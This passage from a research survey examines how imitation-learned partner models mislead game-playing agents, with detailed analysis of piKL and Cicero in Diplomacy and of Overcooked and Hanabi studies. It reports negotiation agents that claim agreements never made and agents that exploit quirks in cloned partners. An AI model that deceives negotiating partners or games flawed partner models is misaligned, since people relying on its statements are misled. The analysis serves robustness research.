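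Some methods work even if the cause is hidden, but they need stronger assumptions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) give the example of airline prices in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. Experts set a profit margin based on seasonal demand, which they know about but the data leave out. The recorded price also reflects changing operating costs, which the experts didn't know when they set the margin. An imitator should try to infer the demand but should not copy the effect of the costs.

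Their solution uses older history as an instrument, a variable that helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current disturbance. One model predicts recent events from events more than k steps ago. The imitator then learns from these predictions instead of the actual events, which the disturbance has affected. In a simulation of the airline example, this imitator came closest to the expert, while a plain clone did little better than random choice.

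Shao and colleagues assume that disturbances more than k steps apart are unrelated and that a disturbance is added to the action, as a cost is added to a price. They note that the right value of k generally can't be verified from data. Their imitator did worse as k rose from 1 to 20, because older events reveal less about the present. Both assumptions are hard to apply to Diplomacy, because orders are not quantities that can be added to, and there is no obvious limit to how long agreements and grudges last.

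Pfrommer and colleagues set the starting state of each demonstration at random, which lets them avoid questioning the expert or using rewards. They then test which features of the input are statistically linked with the starting state. They discard a feature if no part of the starting state is linked both with that feature and with the expert's later actions. This never discards a real cause if the expert follows the same rules throughout, reacts within a limited time and responds only to information that comes from the true state of the system, and if a technical condition on the probabilities holds. In a negotiation game, the state that matters includes what the players think of each other, and a researcher cannot set that at random.

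Most of these methods were developed for disturbances, such as wind acting on a robot, that don't change in response to what the imitator relies on. In Diplomacy, however, if developers remove the false link between thanks and moves, an opponent can look for another one to exploit.

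## How does a wrong link mislead a planner?

A planner can go wrong by copying its own move from the clone, by relying on the clone's wrong predictions of its partners' moves, or by sending a message because the clone overestimates its effect. The last error is the most serious, because a planner that compares many messages tends to pick the ones whose effects the clone overestimates most.

### Copying the clone's move

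A Diplomacy player has far too many legal actions to compare, so a planner can narrow them down by taking a shortlist from the clone, or by starting from the clone's probabilities and adjusting them. Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero to start from a forecast of what a human would do in each player's position, given the board and the conversation.

When an agent playing England receives Russia's false thanks, the clone raises the probability of the convoy to Belgium to 85%, so an agent that simply draws its move from the clone will usually go there. A planner that compares outcomes can still choose Norway, but only if Norway is on its shortlist. If the planner makes that list by drawing ten moves at random from the clone, and Norway has the remaining 15%, the list will omit Norway about 20% of the time. Before the message, it would almost never have omitted Norway.

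### Relying on a partner's move

An agent that ignores the clone when choosing its own move may still use it to predict the other players' moves. Suppose a neighbour thanks the agent for agreeing to a joint attack, though the agent never agreed. In human games, players who send such thanks usually mean to do their part, so the clone predicts that the neighbour will support the attack. If the agent attacks because of this prediction and the thanks were a trick, the support never comes and the agent's unit is left out of position.

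How much harm a wrong forecast does depends on the alternatives. Suppose a risky plan leads to a final score of 0.20 if a partner makes a certain move and 0.10 if not, while a safe plan leads to 0.15 either way. If the partner makes the move with probability p, the risky plan is worth

0.20 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.10 × p,

which is more than 0.15 only if p is above 0.5. A forecast of 0.93 does no harm if the true probability is 0.60, because the risky plan is the better one in both cases. A forecast of 0.55 when the truth is 0.45 is a much smaller error, but it leads to the wrong plan.

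An agent's own habits can also distort its forecasts. The clones in the Cicero project favoured players who wrote more. An agent that writes often and plans with such a clone is therefore likely to expect too much goodwill from its partners, and may defend its borders too lightly.

### Searching for the best message

An agent can also use the clone to decide what to write. For each possible message, the agent predicts the partner's response and finds the best plan for that response. It then chooses the message and plan with the highest expected score.

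In the invented example of the thanks, the clone predicts that the partner will make the move with probability 0.93. If the agent sends thanks whether or not there is an agreement, the real probability is 0.32. With the plans above, the message and the risky plan together give:

expected score = 0.93 × 0.20 + 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.193

actual score = 0.32 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.10 = 0.132

The planner expects to beat the safe plan by 0.043 but ends up 0.018 below it. It would have done better if it had never considered sending thanks. The clone's forecast without thanks is about 0.28, which makes the risky plan look worth only 0.128, so the planner would have chosen the safe plan.

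If there is no agreement, the real probability is only 0.05, and the risky plan is worth 0.105.

### Why a stronger search does worse

Sending thanks is only one bad option, but a planner that can write in English has an enormous number of messages to choose from. The more it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the clone badly overrates.

Suppose the partner makes the move 32% of the time whatever the agent writes. The clone's forecasts are right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The planner picks the message with the highest forecast and chooses the risky plan if that forecast is above 0.5.

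| Messages compared | Highest forecast, on average | Chance of choosing the risky plan | Actual score, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 4% | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 31% | 0.144 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 97% | 0.132 |

The clone is equally accurate in every row. The score falls because the planner keeps only the highest forecast, which is usually one with a large upward error. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

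Messages do differ in their real effects, and a wider search also finds more of those that work. Searching more widely helps if the real differences are large compared with the clone's errors. But it also reaches messages that people seldom send, for which the clone has few examples and probably makes larger errors. Averaging several clones would reduce random errors like those in the table, but it would not remove the error about thanks, because every clone trained on the same records would learn the same link.

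Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, is a search of this kind. An agent that plays millions of games with a clone tries many actions and keeps those that score well with that clone.

### Training with cloned cooks

Most of the direct evidence that agents exploit cloned partners comes from experiments with Overcooked and Hanabi, in which players cannot talk freely. Overcooked players can only watch each other move, and Hanabi players can give only a fixed set of hints. The results therefore concern faults in cloned partners generally, not false links between conversation and moves.

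Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They designed five kitchens, most of them to make coordination difficult. One is a narrow ring where the cooks collide unless they settle on a direction. In another, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

The agent trained with one clone scored higher than the self-play agents when paired with a second clone, but lower than an agent trained with that second clone. Both agents were trained by the same method, so the researchers attribute the gap to differences between the two clones. They also expect clones to resemble each other more than they resemble real people.

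In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start let it earn the points and never learned to play well themselves. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the clone. The result shows that an agent learns whatever earns points with the partner it has. It doesn't clearly show the agent exploiting an error in the clone, because a human partner might also do all the work.

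Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the clone-trained agent scored higher than both kinds of agent trained without human data. In the other two, it scored about as high as the better of them. Its overall lead over self-play was significant when the researchers excluded games in which people did not cooperate (p = 0.01), but not quite when they included those games (p = 0.06). The clone was a poor model of people in two of the kitchens, and the researchers suggest this is why the agent did less well there.

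Carroll and colleagues warn that a clone is unreliable in situations unlike those in its records, and that reinforcement learning will exploit the clone's errors. During training, an agent tries moves that no human partner would make. If the clone responds in a way that earns points, the agent learns to repeat the move, even though a person might respond differently. The researchers suggest having people play with the current agent from time to time and retraining the clone on those games.

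Their planner got stuck when it used the wrong clone as its model, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had made every agent deterministic to keep the planning manageable. Two cooks who block each other and never vary their moves can stay stuck until the game ends.

A planner that relies on a poor enough clone can do worse than one that uses no clone. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained a clone on 20 games played by a simulated human, each in a different kitchen, and tested it in five new kitchens. The simulated human chose to wait more than half the time, as real players do in this fast game. The clone assigned too much probability to waiting and never delivered a soup. A best response to this clone did worse with the simulated human than a self-play agent did.

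Yang and colleagues then trained another clone on the same data, starting from the network of a self-play agent that already knew how to cook. This clone's prediction loss was nearly the same as the first's, but it could deliver soups, and the best response to it was a better partner in almost every kitchen. The prediction loss therefore did not show that the first clone was unsafe to train against.

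### How much of human play do the clones cover?

One alternative is to train with many artificial partners and no human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents separately so that they could settle on different conventions. They saved each one at three stages of training to get partners of different skill, then trained a new agent to play well with all of them.

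With 114 human participants, this agent's teams delivered more soups than a clone-trained agent's teams, and people preferred it as a partner. It also did better with a cloned partner that was new to both agents, although only the other agent had trained with a clone. Removing the half-trained and untrained partners from its training reduced its average deliveries with that clone from 10.6 to 4.7.

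When paired with people, the clone-trained agent again did better than the agent trained by plain self-play, so the human data helped. The clone-trained agent may also have been at a disadvantage, since Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half the data for each clone. Their alternative would be hard to use in a negotiation game, where the partners would also need to know English. The researchers expect that complex games may need an unrealistic number of partners.

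*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) later compared the Overcooked clones with the people they imitate by measuring what share of the onions and of the deliveries each player handled in a game. People divided the work in many ways, and the clones reproduced only a narrow range of them.

This gap can hide differences between agents. Yu and colleagues compared two agents that had trained without a clone. One had trained with varied self-play partners that all pursued the game's score. The other had also trained with partners that had preferences of their own, such as placing onions in the pot. The table gives the two agents' average scores in Counter Circuit, a kitchen where cooks can save time by passing onions over a central counter. Each cell has one score for each of the two starting positions.

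| Agent's training partners | With a clone | With people |
|---|---|---|
| All pursue the game's score | 108.8 and 111.1 | 136.9 and 134.5 |
| Some have other preferences | 107.4 and 106.6 | 158.0 and 155.2 |

With clones, the two agents scored about the same. With people, the second agent scored about 20 points more than the first, or one extra soup per game, and it passed onions over the counter more often. The scores with clones and with people are not directly comparable, because the researchers slowed the agents down for human players. Only 12 people played in each kitchen.

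Preferences mattered even more in a kitchen that offered both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup was quicker to make there, so agents trained only with partners that pursued the score learned to make nothing else. When a scripted partner kept putting tomatoes in the pot, these agents spoiled the soup by adding onions and scored between 16 and 23. The agent trained with partners that had other preferences scored 278.

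Average scores can also hide failures in rare situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote tests in which the right action was obvious, such as taking over the work of a partner who has stopped moving. None of their trained agents scored above 65%. Starting the training games from positions in recorded human games improved the test results, but the average score with unfamiliar partners stayed the same or fell. Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both the test results and the average score, even though all 20 had learned from the same human games and differed only in their random starting values.

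*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) describes a more recent attempt to build that variety into the clone. The clone, called MIMIC, produces a short internal description of its behaviour at regular intervals and chooses its actions partly from that description. A model that handles both images and text supplies the descriptions for training. Different descriptions can lead to different actions in the same situation, and a developer can steer the clone by writing one.

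In Overcooked, MIMIC earned more points than other kinds of clone. But its partners in these games were models of people, and Yu and colleagues showed that tests with such partners can fail to reveal differences that matter to humans.

### A best response that stays close to human play

In Hanabi, a team scores a point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25, and scores zero if it makes three mistakes. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from a website. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.72 points. A best response to the clone averaged 23.19 when paired with it.

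Hu and colleagues suspect that the best response had overfitted, because 23.19 is a high score with such a weak partner. In their account, the agent may find an odd action that makes the clone's network play slightly better but would mean nothing to a person. It may also invent a convention that no human has used, to which the clone responds arbitrarily. A real partner could be confused or give up on the agent. The high score alone doesn't prove overfitting, since a strong player can also help a weak one in ordinary ways.

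An agent trained to best respond to a clone is also not rewarded for learning habits that the clone lacks, such as the rarer conventions missing from Fukushima and Puphal's Hanabi clone. An agent trained with that clone could ignore those conventions without lowering its score until it played with a person who used them.

In the first of three steps, Hu and colleagues create stronger models of people by letting the clone search for better moves, with a penalty for departing from its original policy. They vary the penalty to produce players of different skill, then train a new model to imitate them all. When paired with itself, this model averages between 21.8 and 22.7 points, depending on the skill level.

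They then train a best response to this model, with a penalty for actions that people rarely take. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ × log π(a),

where Q(a) is the score it expects after the action, π(a) is the probability that the original clone gives the action, and λ is the anchor strength, here 0.1. An action that the clone gives a probability of 0.5 loses about 0.07 points, while one with a probability of 0.001 loses about 0.69. The odd action must therefore promise roughly 0.6 points more before the agent will choose it. A small advantage that exists only because of a quirk in the partner model is no longer enough.

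During play, the agent runs a short search to catch severe mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Otherwise, it stays close to what it has learned.

Hu and colleagues ran two experiments in which people played with the agent, with chat disabled. In the first, 56 volunteers of mixed skill each played with the new agent, a plain best response to the clone, and a human expert, without knowing which was which. In the second, a group of experts played repeatedly with the two agents and knew which one they were playing with. The table gives average scores, with standard errors between 0.5 and 2.4 points.

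| Players | With the plain best response | With the new agent | With a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 volunteers | 16.73 | 17.18 | 14.54 |
| The 14 experts among them | 16.93 | 19.29 | 23.14 |
| Experts in repeated games | 21.21 | 22.23 | – |

Among all the volunteers, the difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. In the repeated games, the new agent scored about one point more (p = 0.097) and reached a perfect 25 in 31.9% of games, compared with 22.5% for the other agent (p = 0.058). Neither difference meets the usual standard of significance.

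The plain best response averaged 23.19 points with the clone and scored less with every group of people. Part of that drop reflects the volunteers' mixed skill and the rule that a team scores zero if it makes three mistakes. Experts did better with it over repeated games, but still averaged two points less than the clone had.

Hu and colleagues could not run enough human games to test the three steps separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalty discourages actions that people rarely take, but in a negotiation it does not correct a wrong forecast of how a partner will respond to a common action.

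## How does planning anchored to human play resist a false message?

A clone predicts what people tend to do after a message, but it doesn't check whether the move is good for the player making it. A planning method called piKL adds that check. It starts from the clone's probabilities, then uses a value function, which estimates how good a position is, to raise the probability of moves that lead to good positions and lower the rest. A false message then has less effect because it changes the clone's probabilities but not the value function. This strongly protects the agent's choice of its own moves, but gives much weaker protection to its forecasts of other players' moves.

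### A penalty for leaving the clone

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. The clone's policy for player i serves as the anchor policy, τᵢ. The method assumes that each player wants a high score but pays a penalty for departing from the anchor:

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the expected score, which the planner estimates by looking one turn ahead and applying the value function. The anchor strength λ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the player's policy is from the anchor:

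KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a))

The KL divergence between the player's policy and the clone's is zero if the two policies are the same. It is 0.69 for a player who always makes a move that the clone gives a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if that probability is 0.01. Multiplying by λ = 0.01 gives penalties of 0.007 and 0.046, on a scale where a win is worth 1.

Against a fixed forecast of the other players, one policy gives the highest penalised score:

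πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Q(a) is the expected score after action a, and ∝ means that the planner rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the clone gives one move a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, but the second has an expected score 0.02 higher. With λ = 0.1, the second move's probability rises only to 0.23. With λ = 0.01 it rises to 0.65, and with λ = 0.001 it is almost 1. A very large λ reproduces the clone's probabilities, and a λ near zero gives the best response.

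The other players are also choosing their moves, so a single calculation is not enough. On each iteration t, piKL does the following for every player:

1. It estimates Q(a) for each candidate action, given the other players' average policies so far.
2. It uses the formula above to compute a new policy.
3. It mixes the new policy into the player's running average, with a weight of 1/t.

Without the averaging, players could keep switching moves forever. If an attacker can strike either of two provinces and a defender can cover only one, the defender always responds by covering the province the attacker has just given up. With averaging, the hundredth response changes the average by at most one percentage point.

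With seven players and 35 candidate actions each, there are about 64 billion possible combinations. The planner therefore samples an action for each player on each iteration instead of evaluating every combination.

### What the proofs cover

Jacob and colleagues prove two main results about piKL. The first is that, with a suitable learning rate, the KL divergence between a player's average policy and the anchor ends up no higher than D/λ, where D is the range of possible scores. This holds for any number of players, whether or not their interests conflict.

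This is a loose limit. If D is 1 and λ is 0.1, the divergence can be as high as 10, which would let a player always make a move to which the clone gives a probability of 0.00005. The possible outcomes of one turn usually differ by much less than those of a whole game, so the policies stay closer to the anchor than the limit requires.

The second result, which covers only two-player zero-sum games, is that the average policies come close to an equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. Neither player can gain more than λ × ln(1/p) by switching policies, where p is the clone's probability for its least likely action. If λ and p are both 0.001, this limit is about 0.007.

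In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that piKL provably converges to an equilibrium of the penalised game. With seven players, the proofs support convergence only to a weaker kind, a coarse correlated equilibrium. This means that, in the long run, no player could have got a better average penalised score by sticking to one fixed policy while the others played as they did.

These results hold even if the anchor is wrong. If a false message has distorted the anchor, piKL will stay close to the distorted version just as reliably.

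### Results in games without talk

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy. They measured how well it predicted human orders in 226 games held out of training, and played it against six copies of the clone in 700 games at each setting.

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With only a weak penalty for departing from human play (λ = 0.001), it scored about 5% higher than planners without the penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

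Most of piKL's advantage over the clone came from planning. In games among a mixed group of eight agents, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, a similar planner without the penalty averaged 31.3%, and the clone averaged 7.9%. The standard errors were 0.7 points for the two planners and 0.4 for the clone.

The method assumes that people follow habits but also look ahead. Experiments with chess and Go support this. Jacob and colleagues combined a clone with a standard tree search that, like the method, favours moves to which the clone gives a high probability. Adding the search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3%, at the best setting, for those rated around 1100. This fits the idea that stronger players plan more deeply. In professional Go games, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%.

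The search also beat the plain clone in about 88% of games at the settings that best predicted strong chess players and Go professionals. In Diplomacy, planning was not clearly more accurate than the clone, so those results show only that a forecast can include some planning without becoming less accurate.

### Allowing for different kinds of player

With a single λ, the planner treats all players as equally attached to human habits. For no-press Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced that single value with a probability distribution over several values. On each iteration, the planner draws a λ for each player and uses it to compute that player's policy.

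One can think of each value of λ as a type of player. A player with a high λ mostly follows habit, while one with a low λ looks for the strongest move. Because the player's type is unknown, the planner's forecast accounts for both.

The agent's own λ can differ from the values it assumes for others. If all the values are high, everyone plays like the clone. If all are low, the planner finds an equilibrium that depends little on human habits. If the agent's value is low and the others' are very high, the agent plays a best response to the clone.

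Bakhtin and colleagues used this method to train and run two agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. During play, both modeled the other players' λ as ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1, and chose their own moves with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn they used higher values to make their openings as varied as people's.

BRBot, an approximate best response to the clone, shows what can go wrong when an agent treats the clone as an exact model of people. In games among artificial agents, BRBot averaged 18%, while the Diplodocus agents averaged 28% and 29%. However, five of the eight agents in the test population used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which may have favoured the Diplodocus agents.

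The difference was smaller in the tournament with human players described earlier. The Diplodocus agents averaged only 3 and 4 points more than BRBot, and each agent's average had a standard error of 4 points. By a rating that also accounted for the strength of opponents, they ranked first and third among participants who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that these results don't clearly separate the Diplodocus agents from BRBot or from the best human players.

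Three expert players also reviewed some of the tournament games without knowing which agent had played in each. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about which of the two Diplodocus agents was better, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage over BRBot. People are less likely than the clone to make very bad moves, and a best response to the clone can overfit to its quirks. Hu and colleagues suspected this second problem in Hanabi.

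### What can a message buy?

Cicero uses a distribution of λ values to forecast other players, but a fixed value of 0.003 to choose its own move. It picks the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected score against the forecast of the other players and τ(a) is the dialogue-conditional clone's probability for the action. The Hanabi agent described earlier used the same kind of rule. Relative to the highest possible score, the weights are similar, at 0.1 out of 25 in Hanabi and 0.003 out of 1 in Diplomacy.

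Suppose Cicero is playing England when Russia's false thanks arrive. The clone now gives the convoy to Belgium a probability of 0.85. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report the new figure for Norway, so assume it is 0.10. Cicero will still choose Norway if

u(Norway) − u(Belgium) > 0.003 × ln(0.85 / 0.10) = 0.0064.

Norway therefore has to be worth only about 0.6 percentage points more of the final score.

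Before the message, the clone gave Norway a probability of about 0.94 and Belgium at most 0.06, so Cicero would have chosen Belgium only if it was worth at least 0.0083 more than Norway. The message therefore changes Cicero's move if Belgium's value is between 0.0064 below Norway's and 0.0083 above it.

The same calculation works for any message and any pair of moves. Cicero prefers move b to move n if

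u(b) − u(n) + λ × ln(τ(b) / τ(n)) > 0.

If a message multiplies the clone's odds of b against n by k, the left side rises by λ × ln k. The message can therefore make up for a difference in value of at most λ ln k, provided that it doesn't also change the forecast of the other players. The rule applies to forecasts as well, because under piKL

π(b) / π(n) = (τ(b) / τ(n)) × exp((Q(b) − Q(n)) / λ).

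Multiplying the clone's odds by k changes this ratio as much as raising b's value by λ ln k. The table lists this amount for several values of λ.

| λ | Odds × 10 | Odds × 100 | Odds × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 2.07 |

With a low λ, even a message that completely changes the clone's forecast can't outweigh the loss from a serious mistake. But with λ = 0.3, a hundredfold change in the odds outweighs the value of winning the whole game.

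### Forecasting a partner's move

To forecast the other players, Cicero draws λ from six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a wide range so that Cicero's plans would hold up whether or not the other players do what their messages suggest.

Suppose a neighbour thanks Cicero for agreeing to a joint attack and promises support, but the message is a trick. The clone gives the promised support a probability of 0.93 and a different move 0.07. The neighbour would gain 0.02 by making the different move. If everyone else's expected moves stay the same, piKL gives these forecasts:

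| Neighbour's λ | Forecast probability of support |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00 |
| 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 |
| Average of all six | 0.56 |

At λ = 0.3, the planner still predicts that the neighbour will almost certainly keep the promise, but the low values of λ bring the average forecast down to 0.56. In the earlier example, the risky plan was better than the safe one whenever the partner's probability of cooperating was above 0.5, so an agent with that choice would still take the risk and be let down. The forecast would fall below 0.5 only if the neighbour gained a little over 0.03 from the trick.

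Cicero also adjusts the six values to the position. It raises them all when possible outcomes vary more widely than usual, because the team noticed that people seem less sensitive to small differences in such positions. On the first turn, it multiplies them by ten so that its forecasts include the variety of openings that people play. The same trick on that turn would lower the forecast only from 0.93 to about 0.87.

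Using low values for everyone would protect against tricks but would make Cicero underestimate how likely honest partners are to keep their word. Some people keep a promise even if breaking it would gain them 0.02. For them, 0.93 may be the right forecast, and a forecast of 0.56 would make Cicero turn down a good joint attack. Cicero relies on the clone's forecast and on whether the other player would benefit from doing something else, and it has no separate test for whether a message is a lie.

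The no-press results suggest that the trade-off between predicting people's moves and resisting false messages is hard to avoid. Among the settings Jacob and colleagues reported, a planner with λ = 0.1 matched people's moves about as well as the clone did, while one with λ = 0.001 matched them less well. But at λ = 0.1, a hundredfold change in the clone's odds counts as much as 0.46 of the total score, more than three times an equal share, so the planner has almost no protection against a false promise. Those games had no conversation, so the best value for forecasting players who talk may be different.

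### Three replies to an offer of peace

An example in the Cicero paper shows how the method responds to different messages. Cicero, playing France, has been fighting England. It offers to end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Bakhtin and colleagues then compare three replies England might send.

In the first case, England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. Cicero pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

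In the second case, England refuses because it doesn't trust France. Cicero predicts a roughly 90% chance that England will attack, so it keeps its armies on the coast and uses its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third case, England agrees to leave the Channel but also wants Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero still pulls back its fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend the coast, because moving them out would make Cicero too vulnerable.

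The third reply is the closest to Russia's false thanks, since both messages push the agent towards moves that suit the sender. The planner can reject such moves because it compares their expected results. But England openly asks here and doesn't pretend that Cicero has already agreed, so the example doesn't test how the planner handles false thanks.

Cicero remains exposed if the first reply is a lie, because it has moved its fleet and some of its armies away from an enemy that is about to attack. Cicero's planning accounts for what England could gain by attacking, but in this position Cicero still relies on the reply. Relying on it also lets the two players end a damaging fight when England is telling the truth.

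### Does planning eliminate the weakness?

Bakhtin and colleagues present the false thanks and write that Cicero's planning "eliminates this weakness". They give the clone's probabilities before and after the message, but not the probabilities or the chosen move after planning. The formula supports a narrower claim, that planning keeps the message from causing a large mistake in Cicero's own move, as long as the planner evaluates the moves correctly.

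If two moves are nearly equal in value, the message can still decide between them. Cicero's team designed it this way, and they note that even with a weight of only 0.003 on the term that anchors it to human play, Cicero prefers moves that fit its conversations among those of similar value. This helps it keep real agreements, but the same term also rewards it for acting on an agreement that another player has made up.

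Belgium and Norway may well be close enough in value for this to matter, since both are sensible places for England's army. With the assumed probabilities, going to Belgium by mistake would lower England's score by at most 0.0064, less than a twentieth of an equal share. Cicero's league games lasted up to eight years, with two rounds of moves a year. In the extreme case where opponents found such a choice every round, the total loss could reach about 0.10.

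The choice of candidate moves is another limit. Cicero first draws 30 actions from the clone. It also draws up to 1,024 from a policy that doesn't take the conversation as input, and keeps the 30 with the highest probability under that policy. From these 60 or so, it keeps the 35 with the highest probability under the clone, given the conversation.

The second source helps, because a false message can't stop it from suggesting a good move. But the clone's ranking decides which moves are kept in the end, and a message can lower a move's rank. A move on the longer list is safe if the clone gives it a probability above 1/36, or about 2.8%, because 35 other moves can't all be at least as likely. Norway would be safe at 10%. A move that a message pushed well below 2.8% might be cut, and the λ ln k rule wouldn't protect it, because Cicero can't choose a move that the planner never considers, however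 high its value.

In its timed games, Cicero sometimes kept its earlier list of candidate moves after new messages arrived, added ten new samples from the clone, and recalculated the clone's probabilities for the whole list. A good move from before the false message could then stay under consideration.

The simulated games offer some indirect support for the team's claim. Clones treated a player much better when it sent more messages, but sending more made little difference with Ciceros. However, those games tested the effect of how much a player wrote, not the effect of referring to an agreement that doesn't exist.

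The protection also depends on the value function, which takes the board and recent moves as input but no dialogue. The team trained it through self-play, with a penalty that kept play close to human habits. They had only about 100,000 final results from human games, and a final result is weak evidence of the value of a position halfway through.

Because the value function doesn't take messages as input, Russia's thanks can't raise its estimate of a position in which England holds Belgium. But if the function overrates that position for some other reason, the planner will accept Russia's suggestion and may even reinforce it.

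The value function also misses information in honest messages. Suppose two neighbours have left their shared border undefended. In one game they have spent years planning together, and in another they have just exchanged threats. If the board and the recent moves are the same, the value function gives both positions the same value, although the border is much safer in the first game.

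## How can an agent choose its own messages without mistaking correlation for influence?

An agent avoids much of the problem if it chooses its moves first and then writes messages to fit them, instead of searching for the message with the best predicted effect. Cicero works this way. It also discards some messages that seem likely to hurt its plans, but it still predicts the effects of those messages with a model trained to imitate human players.

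### When one network does both jobs

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a single network on 5,808 negotiations between people. In each, two players divide a few books, hats and balls. The whole set is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the items differently and can't see each other's values. After chatting, each enters the deal separately, and both score zero if the entries don't match.

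The network, a clone of human players, learned to predict every word of a conversation, including the partner's. It gave in too easily, so the researchers tried two ways of making it bargain harder. One was reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the clone. The other was planning with "rollouts": the agent drafted ten messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each with the clone as the partner, and sent the message with the best average result.

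An agent that used both methods averaged 8.3 points against the clone and closed 94% of its deals. With people, it averaged 4.6 points and closed 57%, while the plain clone averaged 4.7 and closed 77%. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The clone kept negotiating when this happened, but people often walked away, even though that earned them nothing.

These agents also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest this happened because, in the human records, a message that begins with "I agree" usually comes at the end, and the partner rarely bargains any further. The people stopped bargaining because they had reached a deal, but in the agent's simulations the words alone were enough to stop the bargaining. This is the same error as the false thanks, made by the sender, and it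 appeared five years before Cicero.

Using one network for both jobs also damaged the language. When both agents learned from their scores, their conversations drifted away from human English, so the researchers kept one agent fixed and added an imitation step after every four steps of reinforcement learning.

### Separating the plan from the words

*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) splits the agent into a part that decides what to say and a part that words it. Each message gets one of 50 codes, which are learned from what followed the message (the next message and the likely deal) rather than from its wording. Two sentences that propose the same division in different words can therefore share a code. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the part that picks the code, so it can't make the English worse.

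In tests with people, the agent with codes and rollouts averaged 7.45 points, compared with 6.99 for a single network with rollouts, and people rated its language slightly higher. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, 1% of the new agent's conversations contained a repeated message, compared with 12% for the older design.

However, the agents still claimed false agreements. An agent offered two hats might answer "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". Yarats and Lewis saw this only in agents that used rollouts, and note that the tactic works on their models but would annoy people. This fits the explanation above, because the rollouts still use a clone to predict the reply, even though separating plan from wording changes how the agent writes.

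*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that haggle over goods advertised on Craigslist. Rules turn each incoming message into a short label, such as propose(price=150). A manager picks the label for the reply, and a generator finds a human-written sentence that fits the label and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning trains the manager to choose among fewer than ten kinds of label, rather than training the system to choose individual words.

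For comparison, they trained three agents that chose words directly, each with a different reward. One used just three sentences for 82% of its messages, and the other two used three sentences for all of theirs. The messages from the agents that chose labels remained readable.

But the label-based agent trained for profit learned to name a price and refuse to change it. It had trained against a clone that often gave in after a few rounds. People didn't, and the agent closed only 22% of its deals with them, while pairs of people closed 91%. A version that followed a simple split-the-difference rule closed 75%.

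The training reward was −1 for a failed negotiation and 1 for a deal at the agent's target price. Assuming that the reported profits cover completed deals only, the stubborn agent's average reward with people was

0.22 × 1.00 + 0.78 × (−1) = −0.56,

and the rule-based agent's was 0.75 × 0.23 + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.08. The agent trained to maximise this reward did much worse on it than one that followed a rule of thumb.

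Developers still separate strategy from wording. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, a simulator sets the counterpart's action and price, and a language model only puts them into words. *TradeWar* (2026) describes agents that negotiate tariffs and keep a plan separate from the sentences that express it. Before an agent signs a deal, a program checks that the terms are valid and match the plan, but it doesn't judge whether the deal is good.

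### Cicero's intents

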